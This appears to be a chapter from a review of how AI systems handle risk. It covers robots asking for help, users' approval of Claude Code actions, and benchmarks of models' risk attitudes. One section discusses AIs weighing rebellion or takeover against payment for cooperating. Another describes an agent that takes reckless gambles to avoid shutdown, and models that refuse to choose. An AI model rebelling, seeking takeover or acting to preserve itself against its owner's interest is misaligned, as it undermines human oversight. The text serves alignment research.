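A robot that asks when it is unsure needs a reliable measure of how sure it is, and language models can be confident and wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking a model's confidence against past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in a method called KnowNo. For a target success rate of 85%, it works like this:

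1. Collect 400 past cases in which the right action is known. For each case, a language model suggests up to four actions, to which the method adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives its confidence in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model was surprised.
3. Sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, rounded up. Suppose this score is 0.8.
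4. In a new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask the person to choose.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being among the first 341, in which case the right option is on the list. This holds however poor the model's confidence estimates are, but it can fail when conditions change. Ren and colleagues also make the cut-off slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of past cases.

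For example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives them confidences of 0.5 and 0.3, both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the confidences are 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. For jobs with several steps, the method scores each past job by the lowest confidence the model gave the right action at any step.

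Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler method to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
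| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of jobs |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of jobs |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans with fewer questions, but the robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot often chose the right plan and then failed to carry it out. The guarantee does not cover these failures, and it assumes that people answer correctly. A weaker language model also met the target, but it would have asked for help in 86% of kitchen jobs.

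The user sets the failure rate, which is one way to express a tolerance for risk. But the method treats all failures alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin. It also ignores how much a question costs. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include both costs. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and must diagnose the cause before trying again. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

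$$\text{act: } 11-10p\qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 6-1.5p$$

The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 59%. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that work with images and text, and found that the cost of a question did not affect how often the models asked one. The models' stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether they were right. In three of six tests, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. Asking still raised accuracy to 70–81%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and the stated costs, not on its confidence.

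### How people supervise software agents

Many people already decide how often a software agent should consult them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

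These users seem to move from approving actions in advance to correcting them afterwards, which makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

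Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later figures that show how widely users differ. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Other users kept approving actions one at a time.

The settings are evidence that people tolerate different amounts of risk from an agent, but they are an imperfect measure. Someone may switch off the prompts because she accepts the danger, has backups, or finds the prompts annoying. The rise with experience may partly reflect who keeps using the product. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced manual approval as the default on most individual and team plans, so a user may now have a setting only because she never changed it.

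### Tired, hurried and uninformed people

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but users may also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

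Approval of this kind can be worse than no action. Suppose a command has a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 200. With a perfectly attentive user, proposing it has an expected value of 0.99 points. With a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands and approves all the others, the expected value is about −0.74, so the agent would do better not to propose it.

Supporters of the fifth view can reply that they never recommended asking about everything. If 97% of answers are "yes", most of the questions changed nothing. When Claude Code asked users to approve whole plans, they rejected 39%. This suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked only a few questions that matter to them, though a user may also reject a plan because she has thought of a better one.

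Some decisions leave no time for a question. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres while its passenger takes three seconds to reply, but it can stop in 40. It has to ask its questions before the trip, such as whether she would accept a later arrival for a gentler ride, and rely on fixed safety limits for anything her answers do not cover.

People may also be unable to judge what they are approving. A user who doesn't understand a command can't judge whether to allow it, but she knows whether she still needs the files it would delete. The agent should work out the consequences and ask her about those. Similarly, an investor may know that she is willing to lose everything without knowing how likely that loss is. Her software should show her the odds before asking whether she wants to make the bet.

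## Sixth view: make the system itself cautious

A software agent that has not learned its user's attitude to risk, and cannot stop to ask, still has to act on some attitude to risk. According to the sixth view, its developers should make it cautious. Some supporters base this on the duties people have to those they act for. Others want protection against an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

### Caution on behalf of others

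Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast proxy agents with off-the-shelf tools. These tools resemble investment funds sold as "conservative" or "growth", in that customers pick a label and nobody has to study how they make risky choices. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model to take a target level of risk as an input, so a developer could offer many risk settings without training a separate model for each.

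Whoever chooses the settings takes on responsibility for the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe care to users and society. They also warn of "responsibility gaps", in which an agent does harm and nobody is accountable. An agent may be reckless because its developers built it badly or because it faithfully copies a reckless user, and a cautious design guards against both.

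In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone choosing for another person should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless they know that the person's attitude is different. An assistant booking dinner for a stranger would therefore take the certain table at Restaurant B. If the stranger is like Nate, he gets a meal worth 4 instead of a gamble worth 5 on average, and he can tell the assistant to take more risk next time. If the assistant gambled for someone like Kate, she might go without dinner because of a risk she never accepted.

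"Within reason" rules out a car that never leaves the garage, but it does not settle how to invest a stranger's savings. In the Charles Schwab table, the conservative portfolio ended with less than half as much money as the aggressive one, so a client whose adviser chose the conservative portfolio by default could complain too. The rule is easiest to defend when a bad result would be hard to reverse and the user can easily choose a bolder setting.

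### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes a different case for caution. It concerns misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money largely as they like, so that an AI that rebelled would risk losing its income. But an AI that is risk neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would turn down any guaranteed offer of less than half the universe.

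They therefore propose training AIs to treat resources such as money and computing power as having diminishing value. Such an AI would prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100. Their example gives it the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

where w is its wealth in dollars. The sure $40 has a utility of 0.330, while the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316, the same as a sure $38. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never reaches 1.

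Suppose this AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, with nothing if it fails. Rebelling then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI believes there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$$

which requires about $394. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. A risk-neutral AI with 51% trust would want 98% of the universe.

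The number 0.01 in the formula is the coefficient of risk aversion. If it is too large, the AI may prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed over a less certain but larger payment for cooperating. Suppose the AI can also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a coefficient of 0.01, it would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, but with a coefficient of 0.1 it would steal. With a coefficient of 0.000001, the AI is almost risk neutral about a gamble of $1,000, and the price of cooperation rises to about $3.94 million. Forethought argues that this could still be affordable for a very capable AI, which leaves developers a wide range of workable coefficients.

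### Why a cautious AI might still be useful

This AI is averse to risk only with its own resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader who is careful with her own money but whose bonus encourages her to take bigger risks with the fund's. An employer can design the AI's pay to have a similar effect. Suppose the AI's work receives a score p between 0 and 1, and the employer pays −100 ln(1 − p) dollars. A score of 0.5 earns $69 and a score of 0.9 earns $230. Substituting this payment into the utility function gives p, so the AI maximises its average score and is risk-neutral in its work.

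The same scheme works however much the AI already owns, because this utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes the AI's choice. The diminishing value of money also need not make a rich AI lazy, because a utility function of this kind describes choices between gambles and doesn't determine how much effort the AI will make for another dollar.

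The scheme needs a reliable score, but some work is hard to judge. An AI paid for research on AI safety could hand in a plan that looks convincing but would not work. Forethought suggests audits, criticism by other AIs, and delaying payment until people can judge the work properly. For the AI with 51% trust, a five-year delay would raise the necessary payment from $394 to about $633.

### Objections and replies

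No payment will persuade an AI not to rebel if it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it gives rebellion a 95% chance of success and people a 90% chance of paying, even an enormous offer has an expected utility of at most 0.90. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their own misalignment and help make later systems safe.

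Critics reply that failed rebellions might be more useful than deals. A risk-neutral AI that tried to take over and failed would warn the public much more clearly than one that confessed for a payment, while a cautious AI might wait until it was strong enough to win. But counting on a rebellion to fail is a serious gamble, because an AI would probably not attempt one without some chance of success.

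An AI that people can buy for a few hundred dollars may still be hard for criminals to bribe if it cares much more about the chance of payment than about the amount. The example AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from anyone else. Developers can earn its trust by paying reliably, whereas a stranger's offer might be a test. This defence fails if the AI trusts the stranger more than its developers.

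Caution can also make an AI disobedient. A cautious AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse. Paying the AI reduces this problem if it could use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it is 90% sure that it could still do so, it expects to soften all but a tenth of possible catastrophes, so it will tolerate an instruction that makes catastrophe up to ten times as likely. Forethought concedes that some instructions could raise a very small risk a thousandfold, and advises against giving this kind of caution to an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare.

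A clever AI might reason its way out of preferring $394 to a nearly equal chance of the universe. But repetition never makes a bad bet attractive to this AI, so it can't use the familiar argument that luck evens out over many bets and a cautious agent should therefore accept a series of gambles it would refuse one at a time. The sure sum that the AI values as much as a gamble is the entropic risk metric with the signs reversed, which adds up across independent bets. One coin flip for $100 is worth $38 to it, and two are worth $76.

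### What current models do

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of language models by finding their certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they value as much as a gamble. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. It faced each of the 11 amounts 50 times. A risk-neutral model should switch from the gamble to the sure amount at 10. Because the amounts rise in steps of one, a model that gambles against 9 and takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of 9.5, which counts as neutral.

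OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The models' answers also varied less when the wording or format changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think the two trends are connected, because a model that just calculates the average gets the same answer however someone phrases the question. Older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often departed from it because of details of the situation.

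Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with less stable estimates than three other leading models. Its estimate varied by 0.312 tokens between repeated runs, while no other model's varied by more than 0.034. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's estimate by 1.459 tokens and left the other three models' estimates unchanged. The text accompanying these results calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but the figures are standard deviations and differences between estimates, so larger numbers mean less stability.

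Five of nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. The table shows their certainty equivalents, along with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices did not depend on the recipient.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
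| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious when choosing for a person, as Buchak's rule would recommend. The test is less informative about Thornley and MacAskill's proposal because the stakes are too small. Their example AI would value a coin flip for $20 at $9.50, so on this scale it would look risk neutral.

The tested models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but far less so than Thornley and MacAskill's proposal requires. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8% of the average for certainty, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. Thornley and MacAskill's AI would give up almost 50%, because it would accept a guaranteed amount barely above the worst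 outcome.

Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 situations that were more realistic. As the manager of a teachers' pension fund, it preferred a sure return of 6% a year to an equal chance of 12% or 2%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. It also preferred making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review to an equal chance of making 80 or 10 that way, and its stated reason was that it did not value independence for its own sake. Such an answer may reflect which outcomes the model prefers rather than its attitude to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate the two.

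They describe the newer Opus 5.5 as even more risk averse, because it often refused to choose. It refused every time when the tokens were for itself, and 69% of the time when they were for a person. But in the decision about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and only 1% when the sure option was listed first. Risk aversion would not depend so heavily on the order of the options, so these refusals are weak evidence of it.

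A model's risk attitude in one setting may still help predict how it will behave in others. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six older models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in wind, assessing patients' urgency and investing money. They recorded how dangerous participants thought each situation was and how boldly they acted at each level of perceived danger. This separates a model that overlooks a danger from one that accepts it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues excluded it when they calculated perfect agreement, so the result is less general than it sounds. The models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did, which makes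 it harder to match a model to an unusually bold or cautious user.

Ordinary safety training may explain some of the remaining caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse. The later trend towards risk neutrality shows that such training does not determine a model's attitude to risk on its own.

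### Training caution on small bets

Developers can safely train an AI on small gambles but not on real chances to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned with small sums carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offering it a safe "cooperate" option alongside gambles for astronomical amounts of resources.

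Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. Training it to imitate worked answers raised this to about 65%, and training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 46%. The rate was highest, at 67%, when the worked answers also covered questions with several equally good options. The effect is large given that the stakes rose by 98 orders of magnitude, but even the best version failed to cooperate a third of the time. If an AI had an independent one-in-three chance of rebelling at each opportunity, the probability that it would rebel at least once in five opportunities would be about 87%.

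The training also made the model more cautious about lives saved and about money for a user. Zhang and colleagues count this as partial success in extending the caution to other goods. For a system that works for people, this also has a drawback, since the case for usefulness depended on the AI being cautious only with its own resources.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a cautious character to a model instead of drilling it on choices. They wrote short sets of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the utility function. One copy of the model answered with these statements in its prompt, and a second copy learned to respond the same way without them. The training situations were open-ended and did not include menus of two options with stated probabilities, so the model could not memorise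 the test format.

The method worked well on two Gemma models, which nearly matched the copy that could see the statements, but on average it changed two Qwen models much less. The best of 12 versions of each Qwen model still did well on unfamiliar formats, such as making the choice through a software tool or reading "likely" instead of a number. They matched the target AI's choices 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the menus. On Gemma, the simpler methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles close to the point where the target AI would be indifferent.

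All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This side effect could undermine the plan to pay for safety research years after it is done. An AI that discounted the future by 50% a year instead of 10% would want about $3,000 after five years, not $633. Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in other traits, including the desire for power.

### When an agent can run out of resources

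An agent can also act cautiously or recklessly without any training in risk, because it stops working when its resources run out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose repeatedly between uncertain options and must stop once their budget is gone. The person an agent works for may not face the same limit, so the agent and that person can prefer different options even if they assign the same value to each payoff.

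Suppose a trading agent has $1 left, and its owner shuts it down if its balance reaches zero. The agent can either earn a sure $1 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning $4 and losing $1. The gamble is worth $1.50 on average, so a risk-neutral owner who can start another agent for nothing would want the agent to take it. But if the agent expects to earn another $10 by staying running, the gamble is worth $1.50 − 0.5 × $10 = −$3.50 to it, and it takes the sure dollar.

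The same pressure can make an agent reckless. Suppose it has $3 and must have $5 by the end of the day to avoid being shut down. A sure gain of $1 would not be enough. A gamble with a 30% chance of winning $2 and a 70% chance of losing $3 costs the owner $1.50 on average, but it gives the agent a 30% chance of staying on and earning another $10. The agent therefore values the gamble at −1.50 + 3 = $1.50 and chooses it over the sure $1.

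In both cases the agent maximises an average, so it could appear perfectly risk neutral in a test with ordinary lotteries. The owner can remove the conflict by making the agent count only what the owner loses from a shutdown, which here is nothing. Spending limits are a common safety measure for software agents, and a developer who sets one should also check how the agent behaves as it approaches the limit.

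## Can a person's attitude to risk be learned?

The first view works only if a system can find out how much risk each person accepts. The other views require less information, partly because their supporters doubt that a system can find this out. One reason is mathematical, since the same behaviour can fit very different attitudes to risk. Another is that people's answers to questions about risk depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

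### One choice, two explanations

In the earlier example of two routes, the fast one takes 10 minutes, or 60 in a jam, and the slow one always takes 15. The chance of a jam is 5%, and the passenger chooses the slow route. She may be averse to risk, minding every minute equally but judging a route by the average of its worst 10% of trips. The fast route then scores 35 and the slow one 15. Or she may be risk neutral and have a flight to catch, so that a jammed trip is as bad for her as 510 minutes of ordinary driving. The fast route is then as bad on average as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 510 = 35 minutes of ordinary driving, and she still chooses the slow one.

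The car cannot tell the two passengers apart by asking about any other chance of a jam. If the chance is p, both score the fast route at 10 + 500p for any p up to 10%, and both reject it when p is higher. The difference matters the next day, when one passenger, with no flight to catch, would want the fast route and the cautious one would not.

A different kind of question can distinguish the two passengers. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.75%, and the slow route takes 10 minutes on half of all days and 15 on the rest. The fast route scores 13.75 for both passengers. The passenger with the flight scores the slow route at its average, 12.5, and takes it. The cautious passenger scores it at 15, because the worst 10% of slow trips all take 15 minutes, so she takes the fast route. This question is made by halving the chances in a simpler one, where the fast route has a 1.5% chance of a jam, the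 slow route always takes 15 minutes, and both passengers prefer the slow route. The common ratio effect arises in the same way.

### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an unlimited record of someone's behaviour reveals about their reward function. They studied three standard models of the person: one who always acts optimally, one who makes noisy choices, and one who also prefers to act unpredictably. All three are risk neutral. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but this ambiguity does little harm in the environment where the learner observed the person, because all of those functions have the same best policies there.

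A reward function that fits a person's behaviour can become misleading when the environment changes. With a 5% chance of a jam, the fast route has an average cost of 12.5. A risk-neutral driver would behave the same if a clear trip cost 10 and a jam 60, if both cost 12.5, or if a clear trip cost nothing and a jam 250. When the chance of a jam doubles, the three averages become 15, 12.5 and 25, so a car that had learned the wrong pair of costs could take the wrong route. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well but differ by as much as their measure of difference allows after even a slight change in the odds.

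The same can happen when the car values the future differently from the driver. Suppose the driver gives a reward one step later 90% of the weight of an immediate one, and the reward function includes an extra 9 points for reaching a toll plaza and a penalty of 10 for leaving it a step later. For the driver, these terms add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so we cannot tell from the driver's behaviour whether they belong there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, however rich the data, behaviour determines a reward function only up to terms of this kind. A car that used 99% instead of 90% would count the plaza as a loss of 0.9 and might avoid it. Terms a thousand times larger could outweigh everything the driver cares about.

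More varied evidence reduces the problem. If the learner knew the average cost of the fast route at two different probabilities of a jam, it could work out the cost of a clear trip and of a jam separately. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that watching someone in sufficiently different environments makes the learned reward reliable in new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

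### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate also worked out which mistakes each model is robust to. With the noisy-choice model, the learner still ranks policies correctly if it misjudges how consistent the person is. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, it is enough that the person chooses the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly optimal person is not robust to any mistakes.

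In all three models, even a tiny error in the odds or in how the future is discounted can produce a learned reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often it happens.

Skalse and Abate leave risk-averse people to future work, but errors about the odds are a closely related problem. Caution can look the same as expecting worse odds, as it did in the driving study by Singh and colleagues. A learner that assumes people are risk neutral and know the true odds is therefore likely to make a mistake similar to those these theorems describe.

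People's impatience causes a similar difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. She divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount rate. At home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she favours joining. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way is generally not enough to identify the best policy.

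### Designed questions

A system that can choose its questions does not have to wait for a person to do something informative. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) starts with a finite list of candidate models of the person, each combining a cost for every outcome with a distortion risk metric. Distortion risk metrics are the class that satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. The system repeatedly generates two gambles with stated probabilities, and the person picks one.

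Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two candidates there is a pair of gambles on which they would choose differently. The proof needs at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, everyone prefers the gamble with the lower chance of the worse outcome, so we can't learn how cautious people are from their choices. The proof also excludes people who look only at the worst case.

After N questions, the system gives candidate ℓ a probability proportional to

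$$\exp\left(-k\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n(\ell)\right)$$

Here Φ is the regret the person's choice would carry if ℓ were her true attitude, so it is zero when the choice is the best one for ℓ. The constant k sets how quickly the probabilities concentrate on one candidate. Cheng and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to her true attitude approaches 100% as she answers more random questions, provided that attitude is among the candidates.

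Random questions can take a long time, though, needing up to 5,000 rounds in a simulation with 36 candidates. Questions designed to separate the two leading candidates worked much faster. In theory, one question can be enough if the costs are already known. But for 36 risk metrics, the question constructed in the proof has 36 options and 73 possible outcomes, which is too complex for a person to answer sensibly.

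The simulated person in these tests never made a mistake. When her true attitude was missing from the list of candidates, the designed questions made the system wrongly confident in a nearby candidate, while random questions left it undecided. The nearby candidate may still be good enough for planning.

### How steadily people answer

Real people make mistakes, and their answers also depend on the task. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the main ways of measuring risk attitudes with lotteries. In a common one, the price list, people make ten choices between a safer and a riskier bet. The riskier bet improves with each choice, and the point at which a person switches to it measures her caution.

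Different measures of risk attitude agree poorly. People are much more cautious when they sell a lottery than when they buy one, and they behave differently when they name a price than when they choose between options. In a study by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious with real money than with hypothetical prizes, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. The methods also rank people differently, so one test could rate Kate as more cautious than Nate and another the reverse. A designer therefore can't correct for the method by adjusting everyone's score by the same amount. Holt and Laury also found little evidence that these tasks explain the risks people report taking in everyday life.

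Asking people about their attitude to risk works surprisingly well. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which a question about general willingness to take risks was fairly reliable and predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. Answers about separate areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5 with one another, and a single underlying tendency accounted for about 60% of their variation.

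Frey and colleagues found a similar structure in 2017, when they compared 39 measures of risk-taking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which uses their data, reports that one general factor captured 61% of the variation their model explained. Seven narrower factors captured the rest, including one for traffic, one for finance and one for choices among lotteries. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their original scores. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as the usual standard for a reliable measure. The behavioural tasks were less reliable than the factors. A larger analysis of 358 measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found that such tasks were less stable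 over time than self-reports, and even than measures of mood.

A person's answers about risk can be consistent over time and still be wrong. Participants in the study by Basu and colleagues drove more aggressively than they thought they did, and might have made the same mistake if asked every year. The title of a 2026 study, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, gives another reason not to rely on one general question. Since traffic and lotteries belong to different factors, a car should at least ask about driving rather than about lotteries or life in general.

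### Telling an agent or showing it

A software agent can learn its user's attitude to risk from her own description of it or from her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Their bonuses could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write the instructions well. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves, and Ellis and Huang checked how many of these the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

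| What the prediction used | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that the model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal Allais-type patterns. Easy questions helped less because most people answer them the same way. The model's own descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so the written instructions did worse because of what people wrote rather than because they were in words. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The model's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and used the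 term "expected value" more.

The gains are small. When the agent knew all 13 of a person's choices, it predicted about one more answer in 13 correctly than when it knew nothing about the person. Choices improved its predictions over instructions by less than half an answer. The test may also have favoured past choices, because Ellis and Huang designed the new lotteries to resemble the old ones in structure. It is unclear whether 13 lottery choices would help an agent book flights, because lottery tasks predict everyday risk-taking poorly.

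Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Among people who showed no Allais-type patterns, the two methods did not differ significantly. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. People with more complicated attitudes to risk may find them harder to describe, though the method based on choices was also less accurate for them.

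Letting users pick the method would not solve this. Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong.

An agent could learn a user's attitude to risk from both her instructions and her choices, but it then needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. When the two disagreed, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An agent's estimate of a user's attitude to risk may therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

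### Does a richer model help?

The expected-utility model in the table cannot represent the Allais choices, yet it predicted people's answers as well as the language model did. Ellis and Huang also tried cumulative prospect theory, which can represent those choices, but with only 13 answers per person, the extra flexibility made no noticeable difference to the predictions.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in a setting where rare accidents matter. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians, and each of its actions can lead to many outcomes, from smooth progress to a collision. Simulated users compared pairs of actions. Some judged the actions by expected utility. Others used prospect theory, with either the usual parameters or ones that gave stronger loss aversion and more distorted probabilities. Two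 learners then tried to recover the users' rewards from the comparisons.

For users who followed prospect theory, the learner that assumed expected utility kept making worse choices than the other learner, even with more data. Tung and colleagues suggest that it attributed the users' caution to a difference in what they valued, just as a car might wrongly infer that a cautious passenger has a flight to catch. For users who followed expected utility, the learner that assumed it did better, because the other estimated unnecessary parameters.

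The study generated these users from the same formulas that the learners were fitting, so the richer learner had exactly the right model, which it would not have for real people. The study shows that ignoring caution can do damage when rare outcomes matter, but it does not show that prospect theory is the right correction for people.

### Rough classes or full models

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with rough classes instead of an exact model. The user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and her answer determines which of five ready-made profiles the system uses. They illustrate this with an assistant that plans when to arrive at the airport for an international flight.

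| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely risk averse | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More averse than average | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | More risk-seeking than average | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely risk-seeking | 1 hour |

The assistant can then adjust to what the user does, but only within the same area. If she keeps choosing tight connections, it should apply that to her travel plans and not to her pension. Experts or data have to supply the table of behaviour for each class, so a poor table would serve everyone in a class badly.

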